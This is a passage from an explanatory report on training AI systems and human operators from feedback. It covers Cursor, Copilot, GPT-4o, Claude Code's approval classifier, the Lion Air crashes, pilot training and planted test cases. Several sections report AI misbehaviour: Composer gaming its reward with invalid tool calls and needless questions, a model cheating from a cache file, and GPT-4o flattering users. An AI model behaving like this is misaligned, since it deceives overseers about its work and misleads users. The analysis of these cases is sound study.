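The expected reward is positive only if p is above 25%. A suggestion with a 60% chance of acceptance earns 0.35 on average, so the model should show it. One with a 10% chance earns −0.15, so the model should show nothing. Engineers can set any threshold t by giving a reward of 1 − t for acceptance and −t for rejection. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and for jumps to other places in the code.

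A threshold of 25% means that three rejections cancel out one acceptance. That ratio is a judgement about how annoying a bad suggestion is, which the log doesn't measure. When GitHub asked users about a similar Copilot feature, some said it intervened too often and others wanted it to intervene more.

### Why the responses have to be fresh

To improve the model, Cursor's engineers estimate how a small change to its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, would change the average reward. The standard formula is:

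∇J = E[∇log π(a|s) × R(s,a)]

Here, s is the state of the user's code, a is the model's action (a particular suggestion, or silence), π(a|s) is the probability that the model takes that action, and R is the reward. J is the average reward, and ∇J is the direction in which to change the weights. Each update makes well-rewarded suggestions more likely and badly rewarded ones less likely.

The E stands for an average over the actions of the model that the engineers are updating. Suppose that in some situation the model shows suggestion A nine times out of ten and suggestion B the rest of the time. Users keep rejecting A, so the update makes B the usual choice. The next update depends mainly on how users respond to B, but only a tenth of the old responses are about B. Engineers could give those responses extra weight, as a hospital can reweight its untreated patients, but the estimate would then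 depend on very few cases. Releasing the new model gives them responses in the right proportions. Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next step.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed. For example, if the old model showed 100 suggestions and users accepted 30, the new one would show 79 and users would still accept about 30. Rejections would fall from 70 to 49, so the benefit is fewer distractions rather than more accepted suggestions.

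GitHub got a similar result without rewarding the model for users' approval. It first trained the model behind its next edit suggestions, a feature that resembles Tab, on finished code changes. The model was too cautious, partly because finished changes leave out abandoned edits and contain almost no examples of when to do nothing. GitHub then recorded volunteers editing code, and later used a large AI model to grade suggestions against written criteria. The table compares the new Tab model and three releases of GitHub's feature with the versions in use at the time. The last column is calculated from the other two.

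| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| Copilot next edit, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| Copilot next edit, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| Copilot next edit, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

GitHub still used acceptance to decide which models to release. Between May and November it tested nearly 30 candidates, and none was good enough to replace the May version.

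### A new version of the agent every five hours

In early 2026, Cursor applied the same approach to Composer, its coding agent, which can search a project, edit files and run commands in response to a request. Most of Composer's training takes place in simulated sessions, as Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes. But Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, point out that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. They therefore added a loop that learns from real users:

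1. The editor records how users respond to the current version of Composer.
2. Software converts billions of tokens (fragments of text) from these sessions into rewards.
3. Engineers update all the model's weights.
4. They run the new version through a set of tests to check that it hasn't become worse.
5. If it passes, they release it and start again.

A cycle takes about five hours, so users could get several new versions in a day. This pace is possible because most users respond within an hour of an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer as agents take on longer tasks, but also clearer, because users will be judging finished work.

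In a randomised comparison, known as an A/B test, edits by the updated Composer 1.5 stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. The published figures don't include margins of error or the number of users. The faster responses may explain some of the drop in dissatisfied replies.

### Two gaps in the log

The live loop also produced two cases of reward hacking, and each began with something that the reward calculation left out.

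**Broken tool calls.** To read a file or run a command, Composer has to write an instruction in a fixed format, known as a tool call. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid call. If Composer succeeds at a type of task 20% of the time, and scores +1 for success and −1 for failure, an attempt with valid calls scores −0.6 on average. An attempt with an invalid call got no score because the example was discarded. Training therefore made valid attempts at such tasks less likely but never penalised invalid calls, so Composer began to produce invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping these examples and counting them as failures.

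Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made and a question left no edit to penalise. Cursor couldn't simply penalise every question, since asking is often right when a request is ambiguous. But the reward did nothing to discourage needless questions, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Staff noticed the fall because they were monitoring that share, and they changed the reward until the share stabilised. The company hasn't published the new formula.

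Tab also gets a reward of zero when it makes no suggestion. This works as intended for Tab because the programmer can just keep typing, whereas an agent that does nothing when asked to fix a bug leaves the bug unfixed.

The second case also makes the A/B results harder to interpret. If an agent attempts only safe edits, a larger share of them will probably survive, so the survival rate could rise while the agent does less of what users ask. Nothing suggests that this explains the 2.28%, but a company would also need to report the number of edits to rule it out.

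Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with when real people are trying to get work done, and that each attempt serves as a bug report. They are partly right, because in a simulation a cheating model simply gets a higher score. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes some training tasks in which an AI agent deleted features from working programs and the model was rewarded for rebuilding them. In one case, the model cheated by recovering a deleted function's definition from a leftover cache file. But the argument assumes that users' responses affect the reward. In both live cases they didn't, and Cursor noticed the fall in editing because it was also tracking a number that wasn't part of the reward.

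Even with a complete log, developers still have to work out which step was at fault. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls before the user reacts, and one bad call barely affects the final reward. A robot operator's takeover at least marks the moment when something seemed wrong. Composer 2.5's developers similarly tie feedback to the point of the error. If the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, they insert a list of the available tools there as a hint and measure how it changes the model's probabilities for its next action. They then train the model to produce those probabilities without the hint.

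By November 2026, Cursor's home page, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, listed Grok rather than Composer under its models, so the five-hour loop is best treated as Cursor's practice in early 2026.

### The update that flattered ChatGPT's users

Users would presumably have disliked the behaviour in both of Cursor's cases. OpenAI had a harder problem with an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which it released in April 2025. The few users who tried the update beforehand had seemed to like it, but OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes it as sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

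OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company thinks that this and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

In an invented example, an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on users' approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval makes up 20% of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.58. At 50%, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.65. Above about 43%, training favours the flattering answer, even though neither answer's scores have changed.

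OpenAI calls this an early assessment, so the thumbs data are only a suspected cause. The update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, which made sycophancy worse in some cases. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem more generally to too much attention to short-term feedback.

OpenAI's checks before release failed. The update did well on the company's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. The company went with the users' approval over the testers' doubts. Since the update had been trained partly on users' approval, their approval in the A/B test was weak evidence that it was good, and the testers were a more independent check.

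OpenAI completed the release on Friday, 25 April, and by Sunday knew something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases over concerns about behaviour, even when the A/B results look good.

### Whether approval measures quality

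Acceptance rates turned out to be a poor target for coding assistants, even though code should be easier to judge than conversation because people can run it. GitHub's *The road to better completions* says the company built the original Copilot to get the highest acceptance rate possible, then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. Suppose users accept a closing bracket 90 times out of 100 and a 200-character function 20 times out of 100. The bracket has the higher acceptance rate, but it saves 90 keystrokes in total, while the function saves 4,000.

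GitHub therefore began to count the characters that users accept and then keep. A later model raised that number by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. But an early version trained with reinforcement learning produced overlong suggestions padded with comments, so GitHub had to add a penalty for unnecessary comments.

Whether users keep code is better evidence of its quality than whether they accept it, because they have had time to reconsider. But they may also keep code with faults that nobody has noticed. The 36 people who oversaw a coding agent in *Looks Fine to Me* would probably have kept many of the silent defects they missed, and a model trained on what they kept would have learned to treat such code as good.

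The best available remedy is to combine users' approval with evidence that doesn't depend on them. GitHub automatically accepts its models' suggestions in real projects and checks whether the programs still build and pass their tests. It also has a separate AI model score the suggestions, because developers don't always want code that passes its tests. Then it looks at how users respond. Each check has weaknesses, but a model that produces padded or broken code is less likely to do well on all of them.

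### How experience changes the log

Users also learn while the model learns from them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied how people supervise Claude Code, its coding agent. At the time, the agent asked permission before each action unless the user switched on automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and the figure rose to over 40% by 750 sessions.

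Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. A turn is the work the agent does between one user message and the next. People with about ten sessions stopped it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each step in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

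When a beginner doesn't interrupt a turn, they have often looked at every action and allowed it. An experienced user who doesn't interrupt may have been watching and seen nothing wrong, or may not have been watching. If engineers treated every uninterrupted turn as approval, the quality of their labels would change as the user base gained experience, even if the agent stayed the same.

Other explanations are possible. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. The comparison also covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have supervised the agent differently from the start, in which case some of the apparent learning is a difference between heavy and lighter users.

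Interruptions are ambiguous as well. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 of them by reason:

| Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| They had changed their requirements | 5% |

The last three reasons account for 19% of interruptions, and none is a complaint about the agent's work. Even the first group includes interruptions over facts the user had forgotten to mention, as well as the agent's mistakes. A reward that counted every interruption as a failure would penalize the agent even when it had finished the useful part of a job.

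The agent's questions have the same problem. Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and Anthropic trains it to ask when a task is ambiguous. This pattern is desirable, but Composer's questions probably also clustered on hard tasks, where edits were riskiest. To tell whether an agent is being cautious or just avoiding risky edits, someone has to check whether the answers changed what it did next.

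### Approving by habit

The default behind the February figures no longer applies to most individual users. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August, new sessions on most of its subscription plans would use an automatic classifier to review each action. The classifier blocks actions that seem destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user.

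One reason for the change was that users approved 97% of permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so a careful reviewer might approve nearly as many. To find out how careful people were, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. In each session, it replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which never ran.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
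|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier caught 89%. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, which looks a lot like alert fatigue in hospitals. They caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so they added little to its protection.

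The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than someone whose files were at risk. Anthropic was also testing a feature it wanted to promote, and these figures leave out how often the classifier blocks something harmless. But the gap is large enough to show that such approvals are poor evidence of safety. An engineer who used them as training labels would have marked 86% of the dangerous commands as safe.

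People are more critical when there is more to judge. When Claude Code presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time. Some of those rejections may be changes of mind, but they probably contain more information than a click on the fortieth request to run a command. Companies that want to learn from their users may gain more by asking fewer, better questions than by training people to stay alert through hundreds of trivial ones.

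### Updates that break users' expectations

Experienced users learn where the system tends to fail, and an update can make that knowledge wrong. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) showed that a more accurate version of a system can make the person and the system less accurate as a team.

Suppose a coding assistant handles 100 tasks and gets only the 20 involving dates wrong. Its user has noticed this pattern, so she checks and corrects the date tasks and accepts the rest. Together they get all 100 right. An update then fixes 15 of the date tasks but introduces errors in 5 of the others. The assistant's own accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, but the user still checks only the date tasks, so she misses the 5 new errors and their joint accuracy falls to 95%.

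Bansal and colleagues call an update compatible if it fits what users have learned from the previous version. They tested standard training methods on three high-stakes classification tasks and found that the updates weren't compatible. Their remedy is to add a penalty for new errors during retraining:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases that the old version got right

The developer chooses λ, which sets the extra penalty for a new error. With λ = 1 and a loss of 1 per error, the update above has a total loss of 15, because its 10 errors each add 1 and the 5 new ones among them each add 1 more. A second candidate that fixes only 8 of the date tasks but introduces no new errors has an accuracy of 88% and a total loss of 12, so training would select it. The user would again catch every mistake, and the joint result would be 100%.

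The penalty can reduce accuracy, and it preserves habits that users might be better off changing. She could stop checking most of the date tasks if someone told her about the fix. Retraining the human operators means telling them what has changed, and OpenAI admits that it neglected this with GPT-4o. It expected the April update to be subtle, so it didn't announce the update in advance, and its release notes included too little about the changes.

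Users could not keep up with release notes for a model that changes every five hours. Each change to Composer was probably small, but small changes add up. A test for overall regressions can miss new errors because the average score may still rise. Comparing the old and new versions task by task would reveal them.

An A/B test with real users should in principle detect the harm, since people bring their old habits to the new version. It might even overstate the long-term harm, because users would eventually adjust. But if the test measures acceptance, it will count the 5 new errors as successes, because the user accepted them.

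## Airline pilots: from flight data and incident reports to training

On 28 October 2018, the pilots of a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX had to override a system that Boeing had left out of their manuals and training. The system, called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), could tilt the aircraft's horizontal tail to push the nose down. It relied on a single sensor to measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Engineers in Denpasar, Bali, had replaced that sensor the same day, and the new one read about 21 degrees too high.

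KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report of Indonesia's transport safety committee, reconstructs the flight to Jakarta. As the aircraft left the ground, the captain's control column began to shake, a warning that a wing is about to stall. The captain compared the instruments, decided that his own were wrong and gave control to the first officer. MCAS then began pushing the nose down. If a pilot corrects this with the electric trim switch, MCAS can activate again five seconds later. The first officer found the column too heavy to hold, and an off-duty pilot in the cockpit warned that the aircraft was diving.

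After 12 activations, about 3 minutes and 40 seconds in all, the captain used two cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim. He later switched it back on, saw the nose-down trim return and disconnected it for good. The crew adjusted the tail with a hand wheel for the rest of the 96-minute flight, and the column shook throughout.

### What the captain wrote down

After landing, the captain made an entry in the maintenance log and filed a separate electronic safety report.

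| What happened | Maintenance log | Safety report |
|---|---|---|
| Airspeed and altitude readings disagreed | Yes | Yes |
| A warning light for the control-feel system came on | Yes | No |
| Automatic trim ran the wrong way | No | Yes |
| The column shook for the whole flight | No | No |
| The crew disconnected the electric trim | No | No |

He told KNKT that he had thought the faults he did report had caused the shaking. The investigators attribute the gaps to his incomplete understanding of how the faults were connected. The cutout switches were also back in their normal position after landing, so the engineer who inspected the aircraft had no physical sign of the override.

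That engineer worked from the symptoms in the log, flushed part of the system that measures air pressure, ran a test and cleared the aircraft to fly. It took off about seven and a half hours after landing. The same faults returned, and it crashed into the sea about 12 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board.

The captain had filed his report outside office hours, so the safety department did not acknowledge it until about 08:30, two hours after the crash. He had also messaged the manager on duty, who thought the event was a routine technical problem.

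### What a complete record could have changed

The engineer repairing the aircraft could have followed the troubleshooting steps for the reported symptoms perfectly and still missed the fault, because the steps did not include a test of the sensor's readings. A message that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed would have led to the right test, but a software error had disabled the message on this aircraft. Without that message, the shaking control column was a valuable clue, because the same sensor triggers the shaking.

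Under Indonesian rules, the first flight was a serious incident that KNKT had to investigate. A manager who knew that the crew had struggled for control and disconnected the trim would have had good reason to ground the aircraft.

The second crew could have learned from a fuller log entry that the cutout switches worked. The investigators think the first captain benefited from similar knowledge, since an engineer had told him about the new sensor before departure. However, the second crew's cockpit recording contains no discussion of the faults that were in the log, so a fuller entry would have helped only if they had read it and acted on it.

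Even knowing the remedy might not have been enough. In November 2018, Boeing and the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), told 737 MAX operators how to respond to the fault. In March 2019, the crew of an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX used the cutout switches, but their aircraft crashed too. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* describes how opposing MCAS became increasingly difficult and eventually impossible.

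The override was also evidence about the design. Boeing had followed FAA guidance in assuming that pilots would respond within three seconds. It expected them to counter each nose-down push with trim, and considered the cutout switches available but unnecessary. It had not tested repeated activations in the simulator, alone or together with the other warnings that a bad sensor would cause. The Denpasar crew pulled back on the column within two or three seconds, but took minutes to find a lasting solution, which was to use the cutout switches.

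Boeing then revised the MCAS software so that it compares both sensors and stays off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. If a false reading still triggers MCAS, it activates only once, and pilots can overcome its force using the column. These changes remove much of the need for the rare skill the first crew showed.

### From flight data to the simulator

Airlines learn mostly from flights that don't crash. In flight-data monitoring, software searches recordings of ordinary flights for times when the aircraft exceeded set limits, such as by approaching a runway too fast. Pilots also report events that can't be explained from the recordings or that stayed within the limits. International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) guidance quoted by KNKT recommends using both flight data and pilot reports to find hazards before they cause an accident.

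Suppose an airline flags approaches that are too fast at 1,000 feet. In one month it flags 300 of 10,000 approaches, or 3%, but 60 of 500, or 12%, at one airport. Pilots report that controllers there often ask them to keep their speed up. The airline can ask for a different arrival procedure and, in the meantime, have pilots practise slowing down late or abandoning the approach. If pilots instead reported confusion about the autopilot's settings, practice with those settings would make more sense. In either case, the airline can check whether the rate at that airport falls.

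A pilot may exceed a limit for a good reason. Flight recordings show how often and where pilots exceed limits, and the pilots' accounts help explain why.

This kind of monitoring usually takes days or weeks. The Lion Air flight recorder had recorded the shaking control column and the trim movements that the captain left out of his report, but an analyst would have had to examine the data overnight to stop the next flight.

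Maintenance data also had gaps. By 27 October, the recorder had captured an earlier speed and altitude fault three times, but crews had logged it only twice. Lion Air counted a fault as repetitive after two occurrences, while its maintenance contractor required three. The contractor also did not use the fault history in the aircraft's maintenance computer. None of the log pages that KNKT received included the standard fault codes that direct engineers to the right repair.

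### How Lion Air changed its training

The airline began responding within hours of the crash, long before the final report. Its response shows how findings about particular events can become new procedures and lessons.

| What went wrong | What Lion Air changed |
|---|---|
| The log entry was incomplete | November 2018: pilots must use the fault-reporting manual and describe defects in full |
| The second crew did not complete the airspeed checklist or start the one for runaway trim | November 2018: extra simulator training on both problems |
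| The safety report waited for office hours | November 2018: events involving urgency or distress calls go through emergency reporting |
| The first captain continued to Jakarta despite the warnings | February 2019: new lessons on decisions in abnormal situations |
| Airline and contractor defined repetitive faults differently | June and July 2019: they aligned their definitions |
| The second captain handed over control without explaining the trim problem | October 2019: a more detailed handover procedure |

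The last two findings took the longest to produce a change, but the handover was critical. The second captain had been countering MCAS with long trim inputs. He gave control to the first officer without telling him that long inputs were necessary, and the first officer's inputs were too short. The force needed on the column reached 103 pounds, above the 75-pound limit in the certification rules.

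Both kinds of retraining could help with decisions like the one to continue to Jakarta. Boeing had records of 30 flights with a shaking column between 2001 and 2018, and only five, including this one, continued to their destination. KNKT calls the captain's decision "highly unusual", but he had completed three checklists, and none included an instruction to land at the nearest suitable airport. An airline can teach captains to use more judgement, and a manufacturer can add that instruction to the checklists.

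KNKT lists Lion Air's changes but does not measure their effect. Better reporting also depends on training, and KNKT found that staff had too little training in recognising hazards. The initial course covered hazard identification and three other topics in one hour, followed by an hour of group exercises. Only about 5% of the reports in the airline's December 2018 safety report concerned hazards, and most of the rest described events that had already happened.

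### Choosing what pilots practise

Airline pilots return to the simulator regularly. Traditional checks repeat a fixed set of manoeuvres, such as handling an engine failure during take-off, and pilots pass if they fly them within set tolerances. Pilots can become good at these tests without being ready for an unfamiliar combination of faults.

Evidence-based training chooses exercises from data and grades broader abilities. ICAO endorsed it in 2013. IATA's *Evidence-Based Training Implementation Guide* (2024), from the International Air Transport Association, describes a three-year programme with 48 hours in the simulator. It consists of six modules, usually two four-hour sessions each, with three phases:

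1. **Evaluation.** The crew flies a realistic scenario while an instructor assesses them.
2. **Manoeuvres training.** The pilots practise demanding manoeuvres.
3. **Scenario-based training.** The crew deals with threats and faults in realistic flights. This is the longest phase.

An airline starts with a list of training topics for its generation of aircraft, based on worldwide accident, incident, flight and training data. Each topic has a priority of A, B or C, which determines how often pilots train on it. For common modern jets, automation management and adverse weather are in group A, aircraft system malfunctions are in B, and engine failure, which used to dominate the programme, is in C.

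The airline then adapts the programme using its own flight data, safety reports, routes and simulator grades. If its crews fly fast approaches at one airport, for example, it could build a scenario around a late request from a controller there. Instructors can also test the crew by introducing faults without warning.

The instructor grades an ability such as workload management on how many of the expected behaviours the pilot showed, how often the pilot showed them when needed, and how well the pilot handled threats and errors. A pilot who shows six of seven expected behaviours, each in only about half the situations that need it, has learned most of the skill but does not use it reliably. More practice under pressure may help this pilot more than another lecture. IATA also tells instructors to look for the root cause of a weak performance instead of only recording the failed manoeuvre.

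Part of the training concerns surprise. IATA warns that a startled pilot's immediate actions are often wrong, and suggests a brief, deliberate pause before acting, such as a deep breath. A design that depends on the right response within three seconds leaves little time for that pause. Instructors can teach pilots to recover from surprise, but designers also need realistic estimates of how long recovery takes.

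### Whether the new training works

IATA's guide draws on a decade of experience and says that many airlines and regulators have adopted the method. Their adoption of it shows that it is practical but is weak evidence that it prevents accidents.

Accidents are too rare for most airlines to measure directly whether new training reduces them. Halldale's *IATA Safety Report Reveals Training Priorities for Aviation Industry* gives a North American rate of 1.20 accidents per million flights. At that rate, an airline with 200,000 flights a year would expect about one accident every four years. If new training halved the rate, the airline would expect about one every eight years, and chance could easily hide the difference for decades.

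Airlines can look for earlier signs, such as fewer fast approaches or better simulator grades. An instructor's standards can change along with the training, so IATA recommends checking how consistently instructors grade the same performance. IATA also says that pilots on these programmes are more confident, but the people who missed silent defects in a coding agent's work were confident too.

The worldwide evidence is also incomplete, since countries had completed and published only 57% of their accident investigations from 2018 to 2023, according to Halldale. The share was 75% in North Asia and 20% in Africa. If accidents differ between regions, training priorities based on published reports will fit some airlines better than others.

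Halldale's *Competency-Based Training Faces New Demands As Its Scope Expands* describes the extension of competency-based training to air traffic controllers and flight operations officers, with further ICAO requirements due to take effect in 2028. An IATA white paper proposes using data from this training in airlines' safety management, where analysts could compare weaknesses seen in the simulator with events in flight.

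### Flying by hand

The more automation flies the plane, the less pilots practice flying by hand, and the harder they may find it to take over when the automation fails. In a January 2013 safety alert, the FAA told airlines that its analysis of flight data had found an increase in manual handling errors, and encouraged them to have pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable. Its 2022 guidance on managing the flight path covers manual flying, the use of automation and monitoring together.

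In evidence-based training, instructors grade manual control and control through automation as related but separate skills, so programming the autopilot well can't make up for poor handling. IATA's *CBTA* page now lists a white paper of recommendations on flight path management alongside its training guides.

More manual practice would not have solved every problem on the Lion Air flights. MCAS operated only when the autopilot was off, so both crews were already flying by hand. The first officer on the second flight had trouble handling the aircraft, but his training records already showed this difficulty, and KNKT does not trace it to overuse of automation. He also spent much of the flight trying to find and read a checklist, which left him little time to monitor the captain. FAA guidance quoted in the report requires one pilot to concentrate on flying, even with the autopilot on, while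 the other watches the flight path and speaks up or intervenes if something is wrong. Crews need to practise this division of work as well as manual flying.

### Why airlines remove names

Pilots who expect punishment for a mistake have a reason not to report it. They might also fly to avoid being flagged by the monitoring software, for example by continuing a bad approach instead of abandoning it. Airlines therefore usually remove pilots' names from flight data before analysts see it and keep the monitoring programme separate from discipline.

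ICAO requires airlines to monitor flight data on aircraft over 27 tonnes and to protect the people the data come from. In the United States, the FAA may not use data from an approved monitoring programme to punish an airline or its staff, except for criminal or deliberate acts. Pilots can also report to a scheme run by NASA, which removes their names. The FAA may not use those reports for enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, a pilot who reported it within ten days can still avoid a penalty if the violation was inadvertent and the pilot meets the other conditions.

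European Union Regulation 376/2014 protects staff from punishment by their employers over events they report, except in cases of wilful misconduct or a severe and obvious disregard of risk. ICAO's standards allow an authority to release protected data in some circumstances, including when it decides that justice requires disclosure. Data-protection law may further limit how employers monitor staff. Pilots can therefore expect protection for honest mistakes, but there is no guarantee that their reports will stay secret after a fatal crash.

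An airline can't retrain a pilot it can't identify. If one pilot flew 12 of the month's 300 fast approaches, the monthly total won't show this, and a general reminder to all pilots may not change how that pilot flies.

Many airlines give one trusted person, often called a gatekeeper, sole access to pilots' names. Analysts can see in the software that the pilot with a particular code number has had 12 events. The gatekeeper then contacts the pilot, hears the explanation and can arrange extra training without telling management who the pilot is. But the pilot may refuse or continue as before, so the airline and its pilots need to agree in advance on when the gatekeeper must go further.

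Airlines can also use simulator training to identify pilots who need retraining, because instructors know whom they are grading and don't need confidential flight data. Lion Air's training records for the first officer on the accident flight showed repeated difficulty with handling the aircraft and identifying checklists. The airline usually responded with more briefings or rehearsal, but the same difficulties reappeared on the accident flight, and KNKT concluded that this remedy had not worked. After identifying a pilot who needs retraining, an airline still has to find training that works and test whether the pilot has improved.

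Protecting pilots from punishment does not guarantee complete reports either. The captain of the first flight reported the event that same night through two channels, and the investigators attribute his omissions to misunderstanding rather than fear. He might have supplied the missing facts, even without knowing why they mattered, if a form had included questions about whether the control column had shaken or the crew had disconnected any system.

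## Exam proctors and baggage screeners: testing operators with planted cases

An organisation can hide a test in ordinary work by inserting a case whose right answer it already knows and recording what the operator does. Unlike a pilot in a simulator, the operator doesn't know that the case is staged. The organisation can then count errors that would otherwise go unnoticed, which an override log can't identify, and show them to the people who missed them.

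A planted case can be a false alarm that the operator should override or a fake danger that the operator should notice. It has to be harmless even if the operator gets it wrong. An exam company can use recordings of exams that are already over, but attaching wrong risk scores to real reports of child abuse would put children at risk.

### False cheating alerts at Duolingo

People take the Duolingo English Test online on their own computers, and universities and visa authorities use the results. Software monitors each session, and human proctors review the recording along with any alerts. One detector looks for keystroke patterns that suggest copy-typing, which means transcribing a text instead of composing an answer.

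In the conference talk *Build AI Systems for Discernment, Not Approval*, Lee (2026) describes how Duolingo tested its proctors. The team chose past sessions without cheating, attached false copy-typing alerts to particular moments and gave the sessions to proctors as ordinary work. The proctors' decisions had no effect on any test taker. The proctors upheld half of the false alerts, although they consistently scored above 90% on the company's routine accuracy checks.

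Those two results are compatible. If 90% of the alerts in a routine check are genuine, a proctor who upholds every alert will score 90%, so a good overall score can hide automation bias. This is only a possible explanation, because Lee doesn't describe what the checks contain.

The team rewrote the proctors' instructions without changing the detector or the interface. The new instructions describe alerts as preliminary, leave the final decision to the proctor, and require the proctor to find independent evidence in the video before upholding an alert. In a repeat test, proctors rejected 71% of the false alerts, up from 50%, but they also rejected 13% of genuine alerts, up from 9%.

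Whether that is a good trade depends on how many alerts are false. Lee gives the detector's false-positive rate as 1%, so it would flag about 100 of every 10,000 honest sessions. Suppose it also flags 200 sessions with real copy-typing.

| | Old instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts upheld, out of 100 | 50 | 29 |
| Genuine alerts rejected, out of 200 | 18 | 26 |
| Total errors | 68 | 55 |

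At these rates, the new instructions reduce the total number of errors if more than 16% of alerts are false. Below 16%, they add errors, though Duolingo might still prefer them because an honest person who is accused can lose a university place.

The published account of the talk doesn't give the number of proctors or sessions, so the margin of error is unknown. The team ran the two tests one after the other instead of assigning proctors to the old or new instructions at random, so something other than the instructions may have changed in between. Real false alerts could also be harder to reject than the planted ones, because something unusual in the typing must have triggered them, while the detector had found nothing suspicious in the planted sessions.

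The test also matters for retraining the detector, because false alerts that proctors uphold could enter its training data as confirmed cheating. Rejected alerts can be misleading too. If the software detects headphones and the proctor sees a hearing aid, the proctor should not flag a violation, but engineers would take a plain "no" to mean that the detector had made a mistake. Lee recommends asking separately whether the detection was correct and whether it warrants a violation.

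### Why people miss rare targets

Airport screeners search X-ray images for weapons that are almost never there. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues that first showed people miss more targets when targets are rare. When they cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, people missed 30% of targets instead of 7%. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, eye-tracking studies have since found that when targets are rare, people look at fewer objects and decide sooner that nothing is there.

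Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more reluctant to report seeing one, but rarity had no consistent effect on their ability to tell targets from other objects. Someone who is unsure about a dark shape will tend to call it a weapon if half of all bags contain one, and to let it pass if hardly any do. This shift in willingness to report was larger in smaller studies, so its average size may be exaggerated.

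The reluctance was greater when people got feedback after every image. Most of that feedback confirms they were right to see nothing, which reinforces their expectation that the next image will be empty.

### Putting fake weapons in real bags

Many airports use threat image projection (TIP), which adds a pre-recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife, bomb or other prohibited item to between 1% and 4% of the bag images that screeners examine. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, describe how it works:

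1. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button.
2. The system immediately shows whether the item was planted.
3. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the fake item. If it wasn't, staff inspect the bag.
4. The system records each planted item as a hit or a miss. European Union rules require extra training for screeners whose hit rate falls below a threshold.

If the screener misses the item, the system reveals it. TIP therefore gives screeners frequent practice in recognising objects they might otherwise never see at work.

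Laboratory experiments suggest that planted targets can improve detection, but their findings on false alarms differ. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for people's tendency to miss rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one raised detection: short bursts of images in which targets were common and people got feedback. The bursts also produced more false alarms.

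In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) instead scattered the planted targets through the task, which is closer to TIP. In one experiment, 32 students searched for a T or an O among similar letters. Planted targets raised their detection of unplanted targets from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant change in false alarms. Eye tracking showed that the students looked earlier at letters resembling the target that the researchers planted most often, but didn't inspect more letters before giving up. A further experiment suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, rather than from the feedback.

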